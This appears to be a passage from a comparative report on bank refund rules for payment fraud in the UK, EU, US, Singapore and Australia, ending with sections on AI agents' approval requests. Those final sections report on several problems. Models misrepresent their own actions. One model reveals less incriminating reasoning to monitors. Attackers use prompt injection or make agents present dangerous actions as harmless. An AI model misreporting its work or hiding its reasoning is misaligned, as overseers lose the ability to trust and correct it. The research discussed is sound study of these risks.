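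- The fraudster pretended to be her own payment firm and used "communication channels attributed to" it, such as its phone number, email address, website or app. A copy of the website or app counts.
- His manipulation led her to make the payment.
- She told her firm and the police about the fraud. She must notify the firm without undue delay once she knows, and no later than 18 months after the payment.

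Once the firm has her report and the police report, it has 15 business days to refund her or explain its refusal. The refund has no excess and no upper limit. The firm can refuse if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect her of fraud or gross negligence, but if she challenges the refusal, it must prove its case. Before it concludes that she was at fault, it must invite her to explain what happened, and it cannot treat her silence alone as proof.

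The condition about communication channels is stricter than the Commission's proposal, which also covered fraudsters who used the firm's name. Someone who calls from an unfamiliar number and merely says he works for the bank may now fall outside Article 59.

The table applies the agreed rules to people from earlier cases, as if they had held accounts in the EU.

| Customer | Whom the fraudster posed as | Status of the payment | Refund under Article 59 |
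|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs E, whose caller made the transfer | Her bank | Unauthorised | Not needed, since the rules on unauthorised payments apply |
| Ms L, who made the transfer herself | Her bank | Authorised | Yes, if staying on the line after she dialled her bank counts as using its channel |
| Mr S, who paid for a motorhome | A seller | Authorised | No |
| Mrs Philipp | A regulator, the police and another bank | Authorised | No |
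| The workshop owner in version A | A supplier | Authorised | No, and she was paying as a business |

Under the UK scheme, by contrast, Mr S and the workshop owner could both claim.

### Why other impersonators are left out

In April 2024 the European Parliament voted for a wider Article 59 that would have covered fraudsters posing as the customer's payment firm or "any other relevant entity of a public or private nature". Mrs Philipp's fraudster would have fitted that description.

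The wider version was dropped in the negotiations with the Council. Recital 79 cites cost and the risk of moral hazard as objections to a general refund right, and these apply to the wider version too, though less strongly. The narrower rule also matches what a bank can control. A bank can do something to protect its own phone number and website, but very little to stop a stranger posing as the police. Article 59 requires payment firms to have safeguards against fraudsters who copy or misuse their communication channels.

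Van Praag and colleagues did not all agree, but most favoured a compromise. Payment firms would be liable whenever a fraudster persuaded the customer that she had to act to keep her money safe, whether he posed as her bank, the police or a regulator. The majority argued that such scams exploit people's trust in the payment system, and that victims who cannot get their money back may stop using banks. They would have excluded romance scams and fake messages from relatives, because those exploit trust in other people, and they thought making banks responsible for them would be too paternalistic.

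Both the compromise and the final rule depend on the story the fraudster tells, which has little to do with whether a bank can spot the payment. A transfer of £400,000 to an unknown overseas company looks equally suspicious whether the caller said he was from the bank or from the regulator. The distinction in Article 59 is sensible if the aim is to make banks protect their own channels, but hard to defend if the aim is to make them stop suspicious payments.

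The EU Regulation has separate rules for suspicious payments. Under Article 65, the paying firm must suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it pays anyway, the customer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. Under Article 83, the paying and receiving firms must both monitor each payment for fraud, and the paying firm must refund the customer if it cannot show that both did so. A receiving firm must send the money back if the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible".

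These rules protect businesses as well as consumers, whoever the fraudster pretended to be, and a customer's gross negligence does not defeat her claim. Article 65 comes close to the duty that Mrs Philipp asked the English courts to recognise. But a firm owes nothing under either article if it monitored the payment properly and had no good reason to suspect fraud. An unusual payment does not by itself justify suspicion, and a firm cannot suspend a payment solely because the payee's name does not match the account. The workshop owner might therefore struggle to show that a £4,000 payment to a regular supplier should have made her bank suspicious.

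Article 57 could help her if her bank had mishandled the name check. A paying firm that fails to carry out the check correctly must refund the whole payment if the money reaches the wrong recipient as a result. The legislators want to reduce the risk of "ill-informed payment authorisations". The firm pays even though the customer approved the payment, because it failed to give her accurate information beforehand. If the check worked and she ignored the warning, she has no claim under this article.

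Countries and individual firms may give customers better refund rights than those in Articles 57 and 59. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a country could extend Article 59 to victims of fraudsters who pose as the police, or only improve the terms for victims the article already covers. The Commission must report on the scope of Article 59 within seven years of the Regulation's entry into force.

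### When online platforms must pay

The EU Regulation partly addresses the UK banks' complaint that they alone pay for frauds that begin online. Under Article 78, a payment firm that has refunded a customer can in some cases recover the money from an online platform or other hosting service. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* explains that platforms are liable if they fail to remove fraudulent content they have been told about.

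Suppose a fraudster puts a copy of a bank's website online. One customer loses money, and the bank reports the site to the hosting company, as Article 59a requires. If the company leaves the site up and a second customer loses €5,000, the bank refunds her and can claim the €5,000 from the company. She does not have to deal with the company herself. The company probably owes nothing for the first customer's loss, because it did not yet know about the site.

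A platform is liable to a bank only if the bank has refunded a customer for an unauthorised payment or for bank impersonation. If a customer sees a fake investment advertisement and sends money to the fraudster, Article 59 gives her no refund, so her bank has nothing to recover from the platform under this provision, even if the platform ignored repeated reports about the advertisement. The rule therefore excludes many frauds that begin online. However, before accepting advertisements for regulated financial services, the largest platforms and search engines must check that the advertiser has permission to offer them.

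Phone companies must take reasonable measures to stop fraudsters from faking caller numbers, but the compensation rule for platforms does not extend to them.

### Proving what the customer did

If a customer denies authorising a payment, Article 55 requires the firm to prove she did. As under the 2015 directive, an authentication record is not necessarily enough, even if the customer used two forms of identification. Under the new text, the firm must also ask the customer about the events leading up to the payment and include her answers in its assessment. It cannot expect her to supply evidence she could not reasonably have, such as a recording of the fraudster's call.

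The words "not necessarily" leave a judge free to accept the record as sufficient in a simple case, but in a case like Mrs E's the record would show only that somebody had entered the right details.

An authentication record is also weak evidence of gross negligence. Recital 82 keeps the usual definition of the term and lists circumstances that courts and firms should consider:

- how new and complex the fraud was, and how the fraudster obtained the customer's security details;
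- whether she had fallen for the same type of fraud before;
- whether she had taken adequate steps to protect her security details;
- whether she had known characteristics that made her more vulnerable to fraud;
- whether the firm had alerted customers to a new type of fraud;
- whether it gave her clear, specific warnings, and whether she disregarded them.

Several of these factors concern the fraudster's skill or the firm's conduct, so a firm that gave only vague warnings will find it harder to blame the customer. But the list is not binding, and the assessment of evidence still depends largely on national law. The legislators acknowledge that countries interpret gross negligence very differently. They encourage but do not require the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, to issue guidelines. Customers with similar cases may therefore still get different results in different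 countries.

### Refund first or investigate first?

On 15 October 2026, the Court of Justice decided in case C-70/25 what a bank must do while it is still arguing that a customer was grossly negligent. The case is known as *Tukowiecka*, an invented name.

A customer of a Polish bank was selling something through an online platform. A supposed buyer sent her a link that appeared to come from the platform but led to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the fraudster used them to transfer about €700 to his own account. She told the bank the next day. It refused to refund her, saying she had been grossly negligent in failing to protect her details.

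The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises the ruling in *Payment services* (2026). Under the 2015 directive, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. It can then claim the money back if it proves that she was. The bank may withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the customer herself committed fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority.

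The Court treated the immediate refund and the final responsibility for the loss as separate matters. If the bank could refuse the refund at the outset, the customer would face the expense and trouble of bringing proceedings herself. Many people would give up over a loss of €700, so the bank's refusal could easily decide who bears it.

The ruling matters for banks that investigated before paying refunds. Many Belgian banks did so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court says banks must refund phishing victims before proving negligence* (2026). Later that month, a Belgian commission on unfair contract terms found that some banks had set unlawful conditions for refunds, as The Brussels Times' *Banks called out for strict phishing refund laws* (2026) reports.

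The EU Regulation lets firms return to something like the Belgian practice. Article 56 still normally requires a refund by the end of the next business day. But if a firm has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence and gives them to the customer in writing, it can investigate before paying. It then has 15 business days to refund the customer or refuse and explain why.

A customer like the one in *Tukowiecka* would be worse off under the new law. The firm still has to prove gross negligence, but it keeps the money while it investigates, and if it refuses a refund, the customer must complain or sue, which is the burden the Court wanted to spare her. In return, firms will not have to chase customers who have already spent a refund. The deadline and the need for written reasons limit how long a firm can delay.

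The change also makes the rules for the two kinds of victim more similar. A fraudster may steal a customer's login details, or pose as her bank and persuade her to make the payment herself. In either case, she may have to wait 15 business days for a refund of the full amount, and she can lose the refund through gross negligence.

### The position in December 2026

Negotiators had settled this text months before the ruling in *Tukowiecka*. The Parliament's economic committee approved it on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

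The Council almost certainly formally adopted its position on 29 October. Its voting results, cited in Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), show a vote of 27 to none on that date. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives the date as 5 November, but the Council's record is better evidence. The later date may come from the Parliament's online tracker, which, according to Berryman, records the Council's position only after the Parliament has formally received it.

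In May, according to Berryman, the chair of the Parliament's economic committee said she would recommend accepting the Council's text without amendments. The committee approved the Regulation again on 1 December (Jornal Económico, *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso da banca por burlas*, 2026). The Parliament lists its final vote for 14 December.

If the Parliament approves it, the Regulation will enter into force 20 days after its official publication. Most of its rules, including Articles 49, 56 and 59, will apply 21 months after that, so probably not before autumn 2028, and the name-check rules will apply six months later. Until most of the rules apply, the 2015 directive remains in force, and a bank that suspects a phishing victim of gross negligence must still refund her first.

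## 2021 to 2026: the United States, Singapore and Australia

The UK makes payment firms refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into paying, and the EU plans to protect some customers in that position. In the United States and Singapore, a customer who sent the money herself generally has no right to a refund. Australia has passed a law that lets such a customer recover the money, but only from a business that did too little to prevent the scam.

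### The United States: who started the transfer

Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts, limits how much a consumer can lose through an unauthorised transfer. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else started it "without actual authority" and the consumer got no benefit from it.

Suppose a caller claims to work for a customer's bank and persuades her to send $500 to a "safe" account. She started the transfer, so it falls outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, treats a transfer by the consumer herself as unauthorised only if someone forces her to make it at a cash machine, so deceiving her is not enough.

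The result changes if the same caller tricks her into reading out her login details and the code on her phone, then sends the $500 himself. In June 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, stated in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that such a transfer is unauthorised. It rejected the argument a bank might make that she gave him access to the account, because a consumer tricked into sharing her details has not "furnished" them. The FAQs are guidance and do not change the law, but they rely on the older official commentary, which treats access gained through fraud or robbery the same way.

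Mrs E and Ms L, the two British women who took almost identical calls, would therefore also get opposite results in the United States. Mrs E would be better protected there in one respect, because she would get the refund even if she had been grossly careless. A consumer who writes her PIN on her card keeps her protection under Regulation E. She may have to bear up to $50 of the loss if she reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning about it, and up to $500 if she takes longer. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* gives the example of a $100 transfer made with a stolen card, where a customer who reports the theft promptly bears at most $50. If an unauthorized transfer appears on her statement and she does not report it within 60 days, the limits no longer protect her against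 further transfers.

A consumer has much less protection against someone she chose to trust. If she gives another person her card or login details along with authority to make transfers, she is fully liable for what that person does, even if he exceeds the authority. Someone who lends her nephew a card and PIN to withdraw $100 for groceries bears the whole loss if he takes $600. Her liability ends only for transfers he makes after she tells the bank that he no longer has permission. The bank cannot know what she told her nephew, so this rule spares it from having to investigate family arrangements. (Whether an AI agent with access to an account falls under the same exception is a question for existing law on AI agents.)

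Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so the workshop owner could not use it for a payment from her business account.

### The suits over Zelle and Citibank

Early Warning Services, a company owned by seven large US banks, operates Zelle, an instant payment network. Zelle payments, like Faster Payments in the UK, are hard to reverse. In December 2024 the CFPB sued Early Warning Services, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. It alleged that customers of the three banks had lost more than $870 million over seven years, and that the companies had let fraud spread on the network and failed to investigate complaints properly. The CFPB dropped the case in March 2025, after a change of leadership, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

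New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning Services in August 2025 over losses she put at more than $1 billion between 2017 and 2023. She alleged that weak registration checks let fraudsters sign up under names resembling those of real businesses, and that the company had postponed safeguards it knew it needed. Early Warning Services denied wrongdoing. The suit concerns how the company designed and ran the network, so if the state wins, the company could have to compensate deceived customers who sent the money themselves, even though Regulation E gives them no refund.

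James's earlier suit against Citibank, filed in January 2024, concerns thieves who got into customers' accounts and wired the money out. Citibank argued that the federal law behind Regulation E exempts wires. In January 2025, federal judge Paul Oetken held that the exemption covers the transfer between banks but not the customer's electronic instruction to her own bank. He let much of the case continue, and later allowed Citibank to take the question to an appeals court before trial. A win for New York would bring many wires sent by thieves under Regulation E, but it would not help someone like Mrs Philipp, who ordered her wires herself.

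Some Zelle users get refunds that the law does not require. Since mid-2023, the network's rules have required member banks to refund victims of certain impostor scams. The CFPB accepts that private rules can add to a consumer's rights under Regulation E but says they cannot reduce them. The drawback of private rules is that the companies that pay the refunds also choose which scams qualify.

In 2024, Democrats in Congress introduced the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which would have extended protection to consumers who were tricked into paying and split the cost between the sending and receiving institutions, much as the UK does. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bipartisan TRAPS Act, introduced in 2025, proposed a federal task force on payment scams but no change to liability.

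Regulation E gives banks a strong reason to keep thieves out of accounts but very little to stop customers from sending thieves money. It also gives a bank a reason to classify a disputed payment as authorised, because it may then owe no refund. A Senate inquiry reported in 2024 that the three banks in the CFPB's suit had refunded 38 per cent of the Zelle payments that customers disputed as unauthorised in 2023, down from 62 per cent in 2019. Some of those customers may have been mistaken about their rights, but the fall suggests that a firm legal right to a refund does not guarantee one when the bank makes the first decision.

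### Singapore: the bank, then the telecom company, then the customer

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates banks, wrote it with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecom companies. They issued it as guidelines, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). The framework allocates a loss in a fixed order:

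1. If the bank broke any of its duties, it pays the whole loss.
2. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company broke one, the telecom company pays the whole loss.
3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

When IMDA proposed the scheme, it explained that the bank is first in line to pay because it holds the customer's money, whereas the telecom company only carries the text messages. *Coverage of Shared Responsibility Framework Against Phishing Scams*, published by the opposition MP Lim (2023), records a reply from Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister. He said that a bank in breach of its duties would pay in full, even if the customer had not taken precautions or the telecom company had also broken its duties. A telecom company can therefore avoid paying for its own breach whenever the bank is also in breach.

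The duties are specific enough for someone to check each one against a bank's records. Chia (2024), in *Banks to have real-time fraud detection from mid-2025*, and MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, a notice from a Singapore bank to its customers, describe what banks must do:

- wait 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, which approves payments, before allowing high-risk actions;
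- alert her immediately to high-risk actions, new tokens and logins from new devices;
- notify her immediately of outgoing payments;
- provide a way to report fraud at any hour and a "kill switch" to block her account;
- since June 2025, watch for fraud that is rapidly emptying an account.

Telecom companies must block text messages that use a sender's name without coming through an approved route, and must filter texts for scams.

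The regulators added the last bank duty after the public consultation. It applies when more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves an account within a day. The bank must then block the payment until the customer confirms it, or notify her and hold it for at least 24 hours. If a fraudster takes S$20,000 from an account holding S$50,000, the duty does not apply, and a bank that has met its other duties owes nothing for the loss.

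### Why Singapore leaves out payments the victim made

The framework covers only phishing that leads to an unauthorised payment. IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)* describes the standard case, in which a victim follows a link in a message and enters her login details on a fake website, and the fraudster uses them to take money. Singapore Law Watch's *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims* reports that the framework excludes investment scams, love scams, hacking and malware. The framework would therefore cover the customer in the EU's *Tukowiecka* case, but not Ms L.

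Like Ms L, victims made or authorised the transfers themselves in 79 per cent of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2025, according to MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). Chris Banks (2026), in *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data*, puts the share at over 80 per cent for the first half of 2026.

Officials have given three reasons for the exclusion. In 2023 the regulators said that payments made without a customer's knowledge or consent were a particular threat to confidence in digital banking. In February 2024 a minister, Alvin Tan, told Parliament that bank safeguards alone could not stop victims from willingly sending money, and that the public had to be vigilant. *Safeguarding Bank Customers* (Lim, 2024) reproduces the debate. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, said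 in 2026 that even sophisticated systems cannot easily distinguish a deceived customer's payment from an ordinary one, and that many of the payments they flag are legitimate.

Gan's point is a good argument against blaming a bank each time it misses a scam, but a weaker one against sharing the loss. The UK's equal split gave receiving firms a reason to look for mule accounts, which they can do without judging what the payer believed.

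The boundary is also less clear than the officials' reasons suggest. Gan described phishing cases in which fraudsters first obtained a victim's login details and then manipulated her into using her banking app to approve payments they had started. MariBank's notice describes the transactions the framework covers as "seemingly authorised", an acknowledgement that a bank's records can show approval for a payment the customer never meant to make.

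Customers outside the framework can ask their bank for a goodwill payment or bring a claim elsewhere. Wong said banks had covered part or all of some victims' losses, depending on how sophisticated the scam was and on the customer's finances, and that MAS had pressed them to be more generous. *Phishing scam victim's bank claim dismissed* (Toh, 2026) reports that a man failed to recover S$3,456 from his bank in the Small Claims Tribunal after a card phishing scam. The tribunal thought that ignoring repeated alerts was gross negligence, but that sharing card details or a one-time code was not. Alerts that help a bank meet its duties can therefore also be used as evidence against a customer who missed them.

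Singapore has put more effort into stopping deceived customers from paying. Under the Protection from Scams Act 2025, police can order banks to restrict the account of someone they reasonably believe is about to send money to a scammer, even if she insists on paying. A detective's warning did not stop the Philipps' payments, but such an order might have. In September 2026 Parliament also empowered police to make banks and telecom companies share information and disable scam accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). Some MPs worried that innocent people would lose access to their money.

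### Australia: any business that failed in its duty

Before the new law, customers in Australia bore nearly all of these losses. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the financial regulator, found in 2023 that customers of the four largest banks had borne 96 per cent of scam losses.

Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. Once a minister has designated a sector, the Act requires businesses in it to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The government chose banks, telecom companies and some digital platforms to be covered first. Codes for each sector are to set out the detailed requirements. A company that breaches its duties faces fines that can exceed A$50 million, and a victim can claim compensation for losses the breach caused.

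Unlike Singapore's framework, the Act protects people who made the payment themselves. It also protects people whom a fraudster tricked into revealing personal information. It can apply to the social media company that carried a fake advertisement as well as the bank that sent the money, which partly addresses the UK banks' complaint about frauds that begin online.

A victim complains to the businesses first and can then go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an ombudsman. Under the government's proposal, as Firstlinks described it, she can name several businesses in one complaint, and AFCA decides what percentage of the loss each must pay. If it found a bank 60 per cent responsible for a A$10,000 loss and a telecom company 40 per cent, the bank would pay A$6,000 and the telecom company A$4,000. If it found that neither had broken a duty, she would get nothing. Separately,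 AFCA's own rules let it consider scam complaints against banks that received the money from 12 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Scam lessons from AFCA*.

Consumer groups objected that a victim has to show that a business broke the rules. The companies hold the evidence, so she usually cannot know whether her bank's software flagged the payment, whether the telecom company's filter was working, or how many people had already reported the advertisement. AFCA reduces the problem because it can ask its members for documents and does not charge consumers, but a victim still has to bring a complaint and wait while several companies dispute their shares of the loss.

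The number of scams makes this a serious weakness. Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, received 234,672 reports in the first nine months of 2023, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud and the Scam-Safe Accord* (2024). Many of the people who made reports lost nothing, but even a small share of the reports would be a large number of cases for a process that examines each company's conduct. The UK's fixed split avoids that examination, but it makes banks pay even when they were careful, whereas in Australia a company that took reasonable steps owes nothing.

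Tan told Singapore's Parliament that the Australian plan was "very similar" to Singapore's framework. Both make payment depend on a breach, but a breach is easier to identify in Singapore, where banks have specific duties such as sending an alert. The Australian plan requires banks to take reasonable steps, which is harder to prove or disprove but also harder to satisfy by completing a list. Once a Singapore bank has met its listed duties, the framework gives it no further reason to spend money on preventing scams. Which? had raised the same objection to a standards-based scheme in 2016.

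### One scam under four schemes

A customer receives a text message that appears to come from her bank. It links to a copy of the bank's website, where she reads that thieves have access to her account and that she should move £5,000 to a "safe" one. She logs in to her real account and sends the money to the fraudster's account at another bank in the same country. The loss is roughly US$6,700, S$8,600 or A$10,000.

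The table assumes that her bank in the UK deducts the full £100 excess, that she was not grossly negligent, and that the Australian duties are in force. It leaves out goodwill payments and the voluntary refunds on Zelle.

| Scheme | If every business met its duties | If only her own bank broke a duty |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Each bank pays £2,450 and she bears £100 | The same |
| United States | She bears US$6,700 | The same under Regulation E |
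| Singapore | She bears S$8,600 | The same, because she made the payment |
| Australia | She bears A$10,000 | Her bank pays for the loss the breach caused |

If the fake website had instead collected her login details and the fraudster had sent the money, she would do much better in the United States, where her bank would have to refund all but $50 if she reported the theft within two business days. In the UK her bank would normally refund the full amount, less at most £35. In Singapore the framework would now cover her, but she would recover the S$8,600 only if her bank or telecom company had broken a duty. The duty to stop fraud that empties an account would not help her, because her loss is below the S$25,000 minimum. In Australia the result would still depend on a breach under the new Act, though she might have other claims against her bank for an unauthorised payment.

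### Evidence of results

None of the three countries has an evaluation like Frontier Economics' study of the UK refund rules. The available figures mostly show that measures other than liability rules can reduce fraud.

In Singapore, reported phishing cases fell by 16 per cent in 2023 and the money lost by 14 per cent, a year before the framework took effect. Scam cases involving text messages fell by 70 per cent in the three months after the government introduced a compulsory register of sender names in January 2023, according to IMDA. The register is a technical control that does not depend on anyone compensating victims. The growing share of scams in which victims made the transfer could mean that fraudsters have switched to methods the framework does not cover, or equally that banks have become better at stopping other scams.

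Australia's reported scam losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024. The new duties cannot explain this fall because Parliament had not yet passed the Act. In that period the government set up a National Anti-Scam Centre, and banks voluntarily agreed to improve their controls. The threat of legislation may have encouraged the banks.

*Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026), a guide for governments based partly on interviews with 36 people in 13 countries, does not try to judge which measures work best, because success often depends on local conditions. Comparisons of liability rules need the same caution. Police in Singapore can block a victim's payments, and the United States has private refund rules, so a difference in losses between countries would be weak evidence about who should pay for them.

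## 2025 and 2026: AI agents ask people for approval

In the scams that these refund schemes cover, a stranger tells the lie and the bank only carries out the order. An AI agent both describes an action to its user and carries it out. If the description is wrong, the user may have nothing else to check it against.

### From proposal to action

The details vary between products, but a typical approval works like this:

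1. The user gives the agent a task, such as paying this week's invoices.
2. The AI model reads what it needs and proposes an action in a fixed format. For a payment, that might be a name, an account number and an amount.
3. The app that runs the model compares the proposal with its permission rules. It lets some actions through, blocks others and refers the rest to the user.
4. For those, the app displays an approval request.
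5. The user allows the action or refuses it.
6. If she allows it, the app carries out the action and gives the model the result.

At the fifth step, some products offer more options than yes or no. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can let a person change the details of an action before it goes ahead, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, explains that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or give a broader permission that lasts for the session or longer.

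An approval request can contain the proposed action, such as a payment of £4,000 to a particular account, and an explanation, such as the statement in version C that the timber had arrived. The app can copy the action from the proposal, but it has no such source for the explanation, which the model often writes itself. The workshop owner relies mostly on the explanation, because she can learn very little from an account number.

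*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly argues that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. In version B, a request that showed the payee and amount accurately would still have misled the owner about the deposit.

### Four causes of a misleading request

Each version of the workshop case has a different main cause.

| Cause | Version | Where the correct information was |
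|---|---|---|
| False information from outside | A | With the real merchant |
| An error or omission by the model | B | In the invoice the agent had read |
| A false statement that the model's own records contradict | C | In the agent's log |
| A display that hides what matters | D | In the customer database |

In version A, the model may have worked exactly as its developer intended. It read a false account number and repeated it. This differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a document or web page. Developers have become much better at preventing prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers safety tests of a model released that September, reports that the share of such attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. But the altered invoice contained only a wrong number, so training the model to resist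 hidden instructions would not necessarily have helped the owner.

Version B omits information but states nothing false. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. It also distinguishes unreliability from strategic deception. That distinction may matter when deciding who was at fault, but the owner cannot tell from the request whether an omission was accidental or deliberate.

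Version C is the easiest to detect, at least in principle, because the evidence was already in the product's log and nobody would have needed to call the merchant.

In version D, the request did not mention the open orders or the missing backup. Coding agents have a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 31 of them, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. A short, routine-looking command can run a long script that the user never sees.

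The causes can also combine. If the agent had wrongly classed active customers as inactive, version D would involve both a model error and a poor display. The *Singapore Consensus* summarises work by Google DeepMind researchers, who expect attackers to target the approval step by wearing users down with requests or by getting the agent to make a dangerous action look harmless in its summary.

### How often people notice

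Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an attacker has made their AI agent act against them. They gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, in nine scenarios. In five of these, the attack came through material the agent read, such as a hidden note in a CV that biased its recommendation. In the other four, the attacker interfered with the agent's memory or tools. The researchers did not present the tasks as a security test.

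Only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7 per cent identified it correctly, although 75.3 per cent had felt confident that they could spot the risks of AI. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they paid more attention to how the agent was working than to what it produced. The researchers attribute such failures partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its output too little. They also note that people are often suspicious of the unexpected emails used in ordinary fraud, while someone who has delegated a task tends to ask whether it is finished rather than whether it is safe.

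These participants were judging recommendations and finished work as well as requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger experiment on approval requests alone, with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent.

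The planted requests accurately showed the dangerous command on the screen, so a tester who read carefully had a chance of spotting the problem. The workshop owner could not have discovered that the account number was false by rereading her request. People probably do even worse at catching harmful actions when the request is misleading.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This fits habituation, in which people stop responding to a warning they have seen many times. The drop could also occur because people who click quickly get through more requests, and so make up more of the group that reaches that point.

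The 13.6 per cent figure warrants caution for two reasons. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, the gap between the two rates is so large that more careful testers would have narrowed it but not closed it.

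### What approval rates mean

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful person would also approve. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, which is better evidence of how much attention they pay. They evidently read some of what it shows them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates do not measure caution in exactly the same way.

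Many users avoid the decision. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Automatic approval was also the most common problem with user review in the file incidents, contributing to 80 of the 290 reported. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they cannot measure how risky automatic approval is, but they show that users often had no chance to catch the mistake.

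Turning off approval requests may be a poor measure of how much someone trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. Some participants also described agents that did more than they expected while staying within the folder they had allowed the agent to use. Because those users had given permission for a folder rather than for particular actions, the agent's developer could say that nothing unauthorised had happened.

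More encouraging evidence comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. They often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions. The workshop owner in version B might also have stopped her agent if she had watched it skip the cancellation terms. But few people use an agent in order to watch it work, and participants found supervision tiring because they had to follow the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen at the same time.

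Experienced users also seem to approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic research that the *Singapore Consensus* cites. This may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that writes software, where a user can often undo a bad edit. It is much less useful for a bank transfer, because the payee may be able to spend the money within seconds.

### Ben Green's objection

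The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green made a broader version of this argument in 2022, before AI agents were in common use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people could not provide the oversight the policies required. He also thought the policies did harm, because they made faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that human oversight would work before relying on it.

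*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. A user often cannot keep up, because she has to pursue her own goal while also granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing the consequences.

The experiments support the first part of Green's argument better than the second. They show that people miss most dangerous requests under common conditions, but they don't show that approval is useless, since Claude Code's users do reject plans and the people supervising agents on manipulative websites did avoid traps. The results suggest that people do better with a few important decisions than with many small ones. They also make it harder to blame someone for approving a bad request, because approving a visibly dangerous command is hardly gross negligence if about six in seven paid testers do it.

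### When the model misreports what it did

Version C depends on a model giving a false account of its own work. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it measured how often its models do this, counting a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. In conversations typical of ChatGPT's traffic, the rate was 2.1 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning model and 4.8 per cent for its predecessor, o3. If approval requests were deceptive at the lower rate, an owner who received 50 a week would get about one that was deceptive.

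OpenAI also asked the models questions about images that it had removed. The older model answered confidently 86.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time. This is close to what happened in version C. OpenAI built the test to provoke the behaviour, so neither figure shows how often it happens in everyday use.

Results for later models are mixed. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover misbehaviour in general, not just false reports. But GPT-6 Astra was also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Developers use that reasoning to look for deception, so a misleading request could become harder to explain afterwards. The log in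 version C would be better evidence if the app recorded the agent's searches itself instead of relying on the model to describe them.

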